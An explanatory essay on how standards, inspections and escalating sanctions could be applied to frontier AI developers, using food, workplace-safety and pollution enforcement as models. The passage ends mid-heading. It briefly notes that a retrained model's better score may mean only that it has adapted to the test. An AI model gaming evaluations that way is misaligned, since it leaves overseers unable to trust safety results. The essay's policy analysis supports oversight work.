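# Enforcing rules on frontier AI developers: standards, inspections and graduated sanctions

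## What are published standards, inspections and graduated sanctions meant to do?

Governments regulate many industries by publishing standards, sending inspectors to see whether firms meet them, and punishing the firms that do not. A published standard is a publicly available written requirement that officials use to judge a firm's conduct or product. An inspection is a periodic visit or test by a public authority to see whether a firm meets the standard. Graduated sanctions are penalties and other responses of increasing severity, from advice and warnings through fines to closure or a ban. Restaurants, nursing homes, aircraft makers and banks all work under some version of this arrangement, and some governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

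Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a "frontier" model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Governments want to check these companies because criminals or hostile states could use such a model for cyberattacks or weapons, and because dangerous abilities can arise in a new model without anyone predicting or noticing them, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued.

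### One breach, from standard to repair

Suppose a restaurant in England keeps cooked chicken in a refrigerator with a worn door seal, and the temperature inside has risen to 12°C. *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* set a numerical standard. With a few exceptions, it is an offence to keep food above 8°C on business premises if harmful microorganisms are likely to grow in it.

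The next step is to find violations, such as a refrigerator that is too warm. Inspectors from the local council usually arrive without an appointment, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Food safety inspections and enforcement*, and look at the premises, how staff work, the types of food and the food safety management system. They visit some businesses at least every six months and others much less often, depending on the type of business and its record. *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* let them enter at all reasonable hours, read and seize records, check the computers that hold them, and take samples for a laboratory. If the owner refuses entry, a magistrate can issue a warrant to enter by reasonable force.

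Haringey Council's *After a food business inspection* explains to owners in one part of London that the inspector gives advice about a minor fault and the council acts formally on a more serious one. The formal step is usually a hygiene improvement notice, in which the officer must state the grounds for suspecting a breach, exactly what is wrong and what the owner has to do about it. The owner must get at least 14 days to comply and may choose a different remedy if it is at least equivalent. Ignoring the notice is itself an offence, and offences under the regulations can bring a fine or, in the higher court, up to two years in prison. Owners can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions, so every kitchen has a reason to keep a temperature log.

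An officer who is satisfied that there is an imminent risk of injury to health can ban the use of the premises at once. The ban lapses unless the officer applies to a magistrates' court within three days, and the council must compensate the owner for losses if the court is not satisfied that the risk existed.

The last step is to check that the problem has been fixed. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Food premises inspections* describes one or sometimes several revisits to check progress on the work. An emergency closure confirmed by the court stays in force until the council certifies that the owner has dealt with the risk.

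Why have so many steps, when closure alone would frighten owners more? The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, answers in its toolkit for inspectorates that officials who can only close a business will very rarely do it, because the economic damage and the political backlash are too great. It wants sanctions light enough for inspectors to use and strong enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the rule. It also wants a follow-up inspection after a warning, since the softer responses depend on somebody coming back. (Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, a model that comes up later, builds on the same reasoning.)

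Published standards, inspections and graduated sanctions are meant to get developers to comply, and punishment is a means to that. The OECD points out that food inspectors neither prepare nor eat the food, so they can only influence the people who do. Most of what matters happens on days when no inspector is present. This also makes the results of inspection hard to measure, because inspectors may have had little to do with a fall in illness.

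### The same chain at an AI company

Suppose a frontier AI developer has published a safety framework, a document setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. In it, the company promises to test every new model's ability to break into computer networks before employees start using the model. A team short of time breaches that commitment by running a weakened version of the test and recording a pass.

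An official who walks through a developer's office won't see that a test was too weak. Finding that breach requires the test records, the model, the people who ran the test, and enough expertise to recognise the weakness. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of access a serious check may require: the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

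Inspection findings also go out of date faster for AI developers than for restaurant kitchens. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and people find new uses for them, so an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Unlike food that a kitchen never serves, a model can cause harm while only the developer's own staff are using it, so inspectors must also examine models that the company does not sell.

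It is also harder to tell whether an AI model has been repaired. A new door seal returns the refrigerator to a known state, which a thermometer can confirm, but retraining a model produces a somewhat different system that someone must test again. A better score may mean that the model is safer or only that it has adapted to the test. The nearest equivalent to closure is an order to delay or withdraw a model, which would hurt the businesses that depend on it as well as the developer. The OECD's concern about sanctions that are too heavy to use seems to apply here.

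### Three kinds of standard

The 8°C limit is an unusually convenient rule, and the differences between three kinds of rule help show why. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a study of food safety, chemical accidents and pollution, links each kind to a stage of a firm's work. Management-based rules apply when the firm plans, and require it to analyse its own hazards and write its own procedures. Technology-based rules apply while the firm acts, and prescribe equipment or working methods. Performance-based rules apply to the firm's output, and prescribe the result it must reach. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, except for the result standard, which *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers as a possible legal requirement for frontier developers.

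| Kind of standard | Food example | AI example | What the inspector must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A slaughterhouse has a lockable store for meat unfit to eat | Model files sit on servers with a specified form of encryption | Whether the equipment is there and in use |
| Process | A meat plant identifies its hazards, sets limits and keeps records | The developer tests each model for dangerous abilities before release | Whether the firm follows its plan, and whether the plan is any good |
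| Result | Chilled food stays at or below 8°C | Risks are "reduced to an acceptable level" | Whether the firm has reached the result, which takes a way of measuring it |

Equipment is generally the easiest to check, because an inspector can see whether it is there. A result can be as easy to check when a simple, reliable measure exists. The 8°C limit works this way, with temperature standing in for the actual goal, that nobody gets ill. Without such a measure, a result standard is the hardest kind to enforce, and no such measure exists for "acceptable" risk. Process standards come in between. An inspector can quickly confirm that a plan exists, and with more work that the staff follow it, but people disagree about what good management looks like.

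The right type of rule also depends on the industry. Where firms differ or technology is changing, requiring a particular piece of equipment forces firms into the wrong investments and discourages better ones. *Management-Based Regulation* therefore recommends equipment rules for industries with similar firms and stable technology, result rules where government can measure the result cheaply, and process rules where neither condition holds. Frontier AI falls in the last group, at least for its gravest risks, because the technology changes month by month and no agreed measure of those risks exists. Its regulators can thus expect to rely on process standards and to have trouble judging whether a developer's process is sound.

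A regulator using a process standard must also decide whether to require firms to make a plan, to carry it out, or both. The study uses a small model of this choice, in which a firm pays a cost *C* to make a plan and only afterwards learns *M*, its own net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. Before planning, the firm has only an expectation of that figure, E(*M*).

- If E(*M*) is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any order.
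- If E(*M*) is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, government need only compel the planning. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- If E(*M*) is greater than *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm makes a plan and then drops it, so government has to compel the carrying out.
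- If E(*M*) is less than *C* and *M* is negative, government has to compel both. The study regards this as probably the most common case.

Requiring a firm to act on what its planning turns up, without also requiring it to plan, can backfire. The firm may stop planning, or may hide options that would help the public but hurt the firm. Similarly, a developer that had to act on every danger its tests revealed, but could decide how hard to test, might test less or hide what it found.

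### What the firm knows, and what nobody knows

That temptation to hide things exists because the firm has information about its systems and conduct that the regulator lacks. This information asymmetry takes two forms.

Hidden information is a fact that the firm knows but does not share. The restaurant owner knows that the refrigerator failed twice last month, and a developer may know that an early version of its model did alarmingly well on a test it never published. Hidden action is something the firm does while nobody is watching. Cooks wash their hands only on the day of the inspection, or a developer switches off a slow safety filter once the assessors leave.

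Regulators can address hidden information by demanding disclosure and punishing lies. *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013* make it an offence to give an officer information one knows is false. But nobody has to answer a question if the answer might incriminate them, so an owner with a failing refrigerator can stay silent about it. Regulators can address hidden action by arriving unannounced or requiring records that are hard to fake.

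AI adds another difficulty, because the firm may know as little as the inspector about what its model can do. A model's abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data rather than from code written line by line, so the developer finds out what they are by testing. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, quotes a joint statement by federal regulators that the workings of many automated systems are unclear to most people and in some cases "even the developer of the tool".

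A duty to disclose does little about dangers a company has not discovered. A developer that is honest and gives inspectors full access could still release a dangerous model. Finding such dangers is closer to research than to checking, and a regulator may have to require that research or do it itself.

### Inspection, audit and permanent supervision

Inspection is one way for outsiders to check a firm. Another is an audit, in which an outside body other than the regulator checks the firm against a standard or against the firm's own claims. Audits of company accounts are the familiar example. Brundage and colleagues want such audits for frontier AI, with deep access to non-public information.

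A food inspector has a legal right to enter, but an AI auditor without legal backing needs the developer's permission. Developers typically give outside assessors access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Auditors also often depend on fees from the firm they judge. The same paper therefore recommends disclosure of financial ties, rules to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

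Permanent supervision means that officials assigned to one firm watch it continuously and may ask for any relevant information. Supervision more broadly is an idea from banking. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines it as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before they go to market, and require changes when a pattern worries them. Inspectors mostly check whether a firm has met an existing standard, while supervisors can also act on dangers that no standard yet covers, which is much of the appeal for a technology that changes quickly. *From Principles to Rules* suggests that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

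Because supervisors have this discretion, firms may not know what they must do to comply, and officials may act arbitrarily or become too deferential to the people they see every day. Wills thinks the risk of deference is especially high where industry can pay far higher salaries than the state. The company secrets that supervisors hold would also attract hackers.

### The binding constraint

Standards, inspections, sanctions and follow-up depend on one another, and the weakest can limit how well the rest work. The binding constraint is the part that limits compliance, and improving the others changes little until that part improves.

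Imagine 100 restaurants with refrigerators that are too warm. The council inspects all of them, but its inspectors carry no thermometers and notice the fault in only 10. Eight of those 10 owners make the repair. If the council now perfects its follow-up, so that every owner it catches makes the repair, the total rises from eight to 10. If it buys thermometers instead and its inspectors notice 90 warm refrigerators, then at the old rate of repair the total rises to 72. Detection was the binding constraint. With thermometers in hand, follow-up is worth more than it was: perfecting it would now add 18 repairs instead of two. (The example leaves out owners who act before anyone calls, for fear of the expected penalty, the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it.)

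Federal law requires inspectors to be present continuously in American meat plants. For decades they examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff", according to *Management-Based Regulation*. Microbes are hard to detect that way, however long an inspector spends on the line. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to work out for themselves where contamination could enter, set a limit at each of those points and keep records. Its officials can check these records alongside their own samples.

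## When does the prospect of inspection and penalty change what a firm does?

Economists usually answer that a firm complies when breaking the rule would cost it more, on average, than it saves. Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* gave this idea its modern form. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He wanted the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder, and it suits companies at least as well as people, because companies routinely compare costs.

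In Becker's model an offender faces a probability *p* of conviction and a punishment *f*. Someone who cares only about the average result, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, will offend when the gain is larger than *p* × *f*. For a regulated firm, *p* combines several things that depend on different people, so it helps to take it apart:

expected penalty per year = *i* × *d* × *s* × *F*

Here *i* is the number of inspections a year, *d* is the detection rate (the chance that an inspection finds an existing breach), *s* is the chance that the regulator sanctions a breach it has found, and *F* is the size of the sanction in money.

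Suppose the AI developer that ran a weakened safety test saves $20 million a year by doing so, and the fine is $100 million. An inspector comes once a year and has a 10% chance of recognising the weak test, and the regulator punishes half of the breaches it finds. The expected annual penalty is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $5 million. Although the fine is five times the annual saving, the breach still leaves the developer $15 million better off in an average year. The fine would have to be at least $400 million to remove the profit, or $4 billion if the inspector had only a 1% chance of recognising the weak test.

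The formula is rough. It leaves out breaches revealed by an accident or an employee, and it assumes the firm keeps the $20 million even if an inspector catches it. It also treats each inspection as independent of the others, which matters below.

### Ceilings

Because the four parts are multiplied together, an increase in one can make up for a decrease in another. The table shows how far each part in the first example would have to rise, with the others unchanged, to bring the expected penalty to $20 million.

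| Part | Now | Needed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year (*i*) | 1 | 4 | Budget and staff |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 10% | 40% | Inspectors' skill and access |
| Chance of a sanction (*s*) | 50% | 200% | Cannot exceed 100% |
| Size of the sanction (*F*) | $100 million | $400 million | Legal caps and the firm's assets |

If a regulator could raise every part freely, it could choose whichever was cheapest to raise, and no part would be a binding constraint. Becker thought the cheapest was usually the punishment, because catching offenders takes police, judges and equipment, whereas a fine only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society therefore loses least by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously. He saw a version of this in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which caught few criminals and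 punished them harshly.

However, the law may cap fines, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. A start-up with $300 million therefore has no more reason to fear a fine of $4 billion than one of $300 million. The threat of closure has the same limit, because the firm's owners can lose only what it is worth. For a very rich company, the legal cap is more likely to be the limit, unless legislators set it as a share of turnover so that it grows with the firm.

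A third ceiling is political. As the OECD warned about closures, officials rarely use a sanction that does too much damage, so *s* may fall as *F* rises. Suppose legislators set a $4 billion fine to make up for the 1% detection rate, and officials then impose it in only 5% of the cases they find instead of 50%. The expected penalty is $2 million.

Suppose that the cap on fines is $100 million and the detection rate is 1%. Even if the regulator punishes every breach it finds, one inspection a year adds only $1 million to the expected penalty. Twenty inspections a year would be enough only if each had a separate 1% chance of finding the breach, and an inspector who missed the weak test because she doesn't know what a strong one looks like will probably miss it on the next 19 visits too. Detection is then the binding constraint, because more visits, bolder prosecutors and a moderately higher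 cap would all leave the breach profitable. Inspectors skilled enough to find the breach one time in five would raise the expected penalty to $20 million, provided the regulator punished every breach they found.

Vague standards lower both *d* and *s*. If the rule says that a developer must test its models "adequately", an inspector who reads the records of a weak test may not recognise it as a breach, which lowers *d*. If she does, the company's lawyers can argue that the test was adequate, and the regulator may settle or drop the case, which lowers *s*. Halving both would cut the expected penalty in the first example from $5 million to $1.25 million.

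Vagueness also puts careful firms at risk of being fined. The incentive to comply comes from the difference between the penalty a firm expects if it breaks the rule and the penalty it expects if it doesn't. If inspectors' mistakes give a compliant developer a 1% chance each year of the $100 million fine, its expected fines are $1 million a year, and its incentive to comply shrinks by that amount.

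### When the inspector reacts to the firm

So far this section has treated the number of inspections as fixed, but inspectors respond to what firms do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called ignoring such responses the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who lived as if he were alone. Police, for example, patrol more when drivers speed and less when they slow down. Tsebelis applied the same reasoning to regulated industries, where firms prefer to comply if an inspection is coming and agencies prefer to inspect if firms are breaking the rules.

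Tsebelis concluded that a higher fine leads to fewer inspections and does not change the rate of breaches. A simple version of his game shows why. Its only addition is that the inspector can miss a breach.

Each year a firm decides whether to breach, which saves it *B*, and an agency decides whether to inspect. Let *q* be the probability that the agency inspects. A firm in breach expects to pay *q* × *d* × *s* × *F*, so it has no preference between breaching and complying when

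*q* = *B* ÷ (*d* × *s* × *F*)

An inspection costs the agency *c*, and the agency values finding a breach at *V*. Let *x* be the probability that the firm is in breach. An inspection is then worth *x* × *d* × *V* to the agency, which has no preference between inspecting and staying at home when

*x* = *c* ÷ (*d* × *V*)

The game settles where both equations hold. Game theorists call this point a mixed equilibrium because each side mixes its two choices in proportions that give the other no reason to change. If the agency inspected more often than the first equation requires, firms would comply, the agency would find nothing and cut back, and firms would start breaching again.

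The fine appears only in the first equation, so raising it lowers the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of breach unchanged. The detection rate appears in both equations. In the table below, as before, the breach saves $20 million and the regulator punishes half of the breaches it finds. An inspection costs the regulator $1 million, and the regulator values finding a breach at $50 million.

| Fine | Detection rate | Probability of inspection | Probability of breach |
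|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| $800 million | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| $1.6 billion | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| $800 million | 20% | 25% | 10% |

With a fine of $100 million there is no mixed equilibrium. Even if inspection is certain, the firm expects to pay only $5 million on average, so it always breaches and the agency always inspects. Under yearly inspection, breaching stops being profitable at a fine of $400 million. With an $800 million fine, the breach rate falls to 20%. Doubling the fine again reduces inspections but not breaches. Doubling the detection rate instead halves both, because each inspection is more likely to find a breach. Breaches would also fall if inspections were cheaper or the agency cared more about finding breaches. Tsebelis likewise concluded that the way to change how often people break a rule is to change what the enforcers gain or lose.

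Much of this depends on whether the agency can commit to an inspection policy. In Tsebelis's model, the agency reconsiders its inspections whenever firms change their behaviour. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, whose 1992 objections are described by Franckx (2002) in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, thought it more realistic for the police to announce a policy and stick to it, even when it no longer serves their interests. If the agency in the second row could commit to inspecting slightly more than half the time, every firm would comply. A higher fine would then let it secure compliance with fewer inspections, but it would have to keep inspecting firms that it knows are complying.

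Tsebelis also gave each side an all-or-nothing choice. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen compared this to a shopper who can buy only 50 apples or none. She may still buy none after the price falls, though she would have bought two or three if the shop sold them singly. A developer has more than two options, since it can shorten a safety test by a day or by a month. When firms can choose how far to depart from a rule, a higher fine can make them depart from it less.

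Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that the result holds in some cases and fails in others. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models in which penalties again changed only what the police did. Franckx modelled an agency that cannot commit itself and detects every breach it inspects. In that model, small changes in fines altered only how often the agency inspected, while large ones could move firms to a different level of compliance, much as the jump from $100 million to $800 million does in the table.

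Real regulators differ in how well they can commit to inspections. The US Department of Agriculture can't pull its inspectors out of meat plants after a clean year, because the law requires them to be there. An agency that argues for its budget every year is closer to the one Tsebelis described, since inspectors look like a waste of money after several years without a scandal. His result is best read as a warning that such agencies may use a larger fine as an excuse for fewer visits.

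As evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences in which Nagin judged the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime at all. This gives little support, because poor data would have hidden a real effect too.

### What an inspection does to the firm that gets one

Researchers have better data on workplace safety, but they can't simply compare inspected firms with others, because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened. Such workplaces tend to be dangerous, and their injury rates tend to fall after a bad year with or without an inspection.

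From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not chosen, each matched by industry and part of the state. The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries, as Levine (2012) explained in congressional testimony with the same title.

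After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business, though its estimates for sales were too imprecise to rule out a drop of 8%.

Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the US Department of Labor rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had selected firms, so they couldn't identify the firms on it that were not selected. They had to match the selected firms with similar ones instead, and unmeasured differences between the two groups may remain.

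The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that did have a usable lottery, covering 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports much smaller effects in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Workplaces that the lottery chose had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, and those that inspectors visited had about 4% fewer. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the finding just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes the comparison less clear. Each visit cost about $3,400 and, if the effect is real, prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

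Inspections therefore probably make the inspected workplace slightly to moderately safer. Neither study measures the effect of the *prospect* of inspection. Levine suggested that a visit might work because the firm repairs what the inspector found, learns from the inspector, or pays more attention to safety afterwards, and only some of that is fear of a penalty. He also noted that his method cannot detect any effect on firms that only heard about the visit.

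### What a press release does to the neighbours

In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, adopted a common rule that it would send a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines if an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to study how the publicity affected other employers. A workplace with fines of $41,000 is much like one with fines of $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the news. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not plan around it.

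After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Serious accidents also became rarer, according to Johnson's 2017 draft of the paper.

His best-known figure is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, a trade magazine article, explains the calculation. In the three years after a press release, OSHA typically carried out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and these found about 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduces violations at its next inspection by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives 194, and rounding may explain the gap between that and 210. The 2017 draft gave the figure as "at least 40". The evidence that press releases improve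 compliance is much stronger than the estimate of how many inspections would have the same effect, which depends on how many similar workplaces are nearby and on what one inspection achieves.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told the magazine that too many other things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. The cutoff answers this fairly well, since those other things should be about the same on either side of $40,000. He also complained, more persuasively, that a firm with many small violations may never reach the cutoff, even if it is more dangerous than a firm with one large violation. The first Trump administration dropped the policy.

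The expected fine can hardly explain the neighbours' reaction. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the country's 8 million workplaces in 2016. Even if inspectors missed nothing and fined every breach $40,000, the average workplace's expected penalty would be less than $400 a year. Johnson found that the strength of trade unions explained the reaction better. After a press release, workplaces improved a great deal where unions were strong, even if they had no union of their own, but did not improve where unions were weak. Employers seem to have feared that workers would use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

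### Certain or severe?

Becker reported that judges commonly believe a greater chance of conviction deters people more than a heavier punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk. A 10% chance of a $100 million fine and a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine both cost $10 million on average. Someone who enjoys risk would prefer the second, because he will almost certainly escape the fine, while a cautious person would prefer the first, because the worst outcome is milder. Rare and enormous fines should therefore work well on cautious firms and badly on reckless ones, which are presumably the firms a regulator worries about most.

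Early American data on seven serious crimes fitted the judges' belief. In the studies Becker cited, a higher chance of conviction and more severe punishment were both associated with fewer offences, and the chance of conviction usually mattered more. Tsebelis, writing about two decades after Becker's essay, thought that research had established an effect for the frequency of enforcement but not for the size of the penalty. This evidence is old, and most of it concerns individuals who commit theft or assault, so we can learn little from it about companies.

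For companies, the closest evidence comes from pollution control. Johnson's draft cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that when an inspection by the US Environmental Protection Agency ended in a fine, violations fell substantially across the state. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Other firms seem to notice whether the regulator punishes what it finds (*s* in the formula). The study compares a fine with no fine, so it can't show whether doubling an existing fine would help.

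Managers may also give less weight to the size of a fine than to a likely inspection next month. Shareholders pay the fine, and it may arrive years after the decision that caused it, when the manager responsible has left.

### Belief, duty and reputation

The formula uses the true chances of inspection and detection, but managers act on their own estimates. Since OSHA reaches so few workplaces, many managers may hardly know that it inspects, and a story about a fined competitor could raise their estimate of *i* even if OSHA makes no extra visits. Conversely, if a regulator doubles its inspections but nobody notices, uninspected firms' expectations stay the same.

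Some firms break rules without knowing it. The United States has hundreds of workplace safety standards, and a manager who wrongly thinks the firm complies with all of them will not respond to the threat of any penalty. Clearer rules can help, and so can inspectors who explain them.

The California results hint at plain inattention as well. Injury claims cost the firms in the study about $25,000 a year on average, so a 26% reduction was worth about $6,600 a year to an employer or its insurer. If the improvements cost less than that, a firm that calculated as Becker's offenders do would have made them before the inspector came. (The study didn't measure what they cost.)

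Other firms obey because they think they should. Becker allowed for this with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to do something illegal, which he thought education might change. The model is therefore consistent with dutiful firms, but a regulator can't use it to predict which firms those are. High compliance is also poor evidence that penalties work, because many firms might have complied anyway.

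Reputation is easier to fit into the formula, since it adds to the cost of a sanction. Suppose that news of the weakened safety test would cost the developer $300 million in lost customers and staff, on top of the $100 million fine. The expected penalty in the first example rises from $5 million to $20 million, enough to remove the profit from the breach. No law caps this loss, but it depends on people who learn of the breach and can act on it, as the unions could. It also depends on somebody finding the breach. At a detection rate of 1%, the expected cost of the fine and the bad publicity together is $2 million a year.

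## Do sanctions that escalate step by step work better than fixed ones?

Escalating sanctions can get more compliance out of the same fines, provided inspectors can tell which firms are complying. The calculations so far applied the same penalty to every breach, whatever the firm had done before. Many regulators instead begin with advice and get tougher if the firm doesn't respond. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) set out the best-known argument for this approach, the enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation*.

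### The steps of the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid has six steps. The regulator first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then brings a criminal prosecution. After that it temporarily closes the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and finally it revokes the licence permanently. Each layer's width shows how often the regulator uses that step, and the pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases end at the bottom. The steps differ between industries, and they thought this set might suit workplace safety or pollution but not banking.

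The regulator toughens its response when a firm refuses to comply and eases it when the firm begins to. For the AI developer that weakened its safety test, officials might first explain why the test was too weak and ask for a new one. They would fine the company only if it refused or weakened a test again.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it makes each firm write its own rules, which officials approve and enforce. At the next step, the government writes detailed rules and lets officials decide whether to punish violations. At the last step, officials must punish them. The threat of stricter regulation gives trade associations a reason to discipline their members.

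### Tit for tat

Game theorists call the rule for moving up and down "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Ayres and Braithwaite took it from John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firm can comply or evade the rules, and the regulator can be gentle or tough. In a single round, the firm gains by evading and the regulator gains by being tough, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

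Suppose compliance costs a firm $3 million a year under a gentle regulator, while evasion costs it $1 million in the first year and $4 million a year after that, once the regulator has turned tough. Evasion is cheaper over two years ($5 million against $6 million) but more expensive over five ($17 million against $15 million). The strategy therefore depends on the two sides expecting to meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator meets only once, such as a foreign trader at customs.

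Forgiveness matters as much as retaliation, because a firm that expects harsh treatment whatever it does has little reason to repair anything.

Braithwaite had reached the same rule differently, through years of interviewing managers and watching inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Some managers thought only of profit. Others spent money on what they believed the law or their residents' interests required, even when doing nothing carried almost no legal risk. Many did both at different times. Starting with punishment insults willing managers and makes them resist, while never going beyond persuasion lets the others take advantage. An inspector usually can't tell in advance which kind of manager she is facing, so it makes sense to start gently and see how the manager responds.

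Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience with US price controls during the Second World War to estimate how many firms need the threat of sanctions to comply. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impression, and there is no reason to expect them to hold in another industry.

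### Why keep a severe sanction that nobody uses?

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the sanctions available to a regulator, the less often it has to escalate. A firm takes a polite letter seriously if it knows that ignoring the letter leads to a fine, and ignoring the fine to something worse. A regulator that can close firms can also stop one that no fine would deter, such as a nursing home whose owner resents the government so much that he would rather go out of business than obey.

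Severe sanctions alone aren't enough, because a broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't credibly threaten to do so over a small fault. The OECD makes the same point about closures. A regulator that can impose only small fines can't deter a bold firm from breaches that gain it more than the fine. Intermediate sanctions let a regulator respond in proportion to the breach. They also let it penalize delay, without which a firm may drag out negotiations even when it would benefit from complying.

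In support, Ayres and Braithwaite point to a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. It identified a group, which they call "benign big guns", that had enormous powers but almost never used them and hardly ever prosecuted anyone. One was a central bank that could take over other banks. But the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved more compliance than the rest, so they may have rarely punished companies because they had persuaded them to comply or because they had given in to them.

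The pyramid is particularly vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry instead of the public, because it requires inspectors and managers to cooperate over many years. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives citizen groups a role alongside the regulator and the firm. A trade union, for example, could monitor whether an employer makes the repairs it promised. Johnson found that bad publicity improved safety only where unions were strong, which suggests that such groups can put pressure on firms but doesn't show that they keep officials honest.

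### Why firms comply when fines are low

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used escalation to explain a puzzle about American pollution control. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same puzzle, firms complied a good deal of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it found, and the penalty a pursued firm could expect was small compared with the cost of complying. The expected-penalty formula can't explain this level of compliance.

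Harrington's model divides firms into two groups, the first for those with good records. If inspectors catch one of these firms in breach, they move it to the second group, where inspections are more frequent and fines heavier. It can return to the first group by complying.

In this invented example, running a pollution filter costs a factory $10,000 a year, and the law caps the fine at $10,000. Factories in the normal group have a 10% chance of inspection each year. Inspectors don't fine the factories they catch there but move them to a watched group, where the chance of inspection is 40% and a breach brings the full fine. A watched factory that passes an inspection returns to the normal group. For now, the example assumes that inspectors never miss a breach.

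| What the factory does | Average cost per year in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always runs the filter | $10,000 |
| Never runs the filter, and so ends up permanently in the watched group | $4,000 |
| Runs the filter only while in the watched group | $2,000 |

The last strategy is the cheapest. In the watched group, the factory spends $10,000 a year on the filter, although the expected fine is only $4,000, because passing an inspection lets it switch the filter off again for ten years on average. It never pays a fine, and its stays in the watched group average two and a half years, so it runs the filter a fifth of the time.

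Under this scheme the average factory has a 16% chance of inspection each year. If inspectors spread the same number of visits evenly and fined every breach $10,000, the expected penalty would be $1,600 and no factory would ever run its filter. Escalation therefore raises compliance without any more inspections, but from zero to only 20% of the time. It also works only if managers give enough weight to future costs. A manager who values each year's costs at only 80% of the previous year's would do better to stay in the watched group and pay the fines.

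Raymond (1999) pointed out in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington had assumed identical firms whose compliance costs the regulator knows. Without those assumptions, the result doesn't always hold. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory by moving participants between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attribute to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy.

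*Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

### What escalation adds to air pollution control

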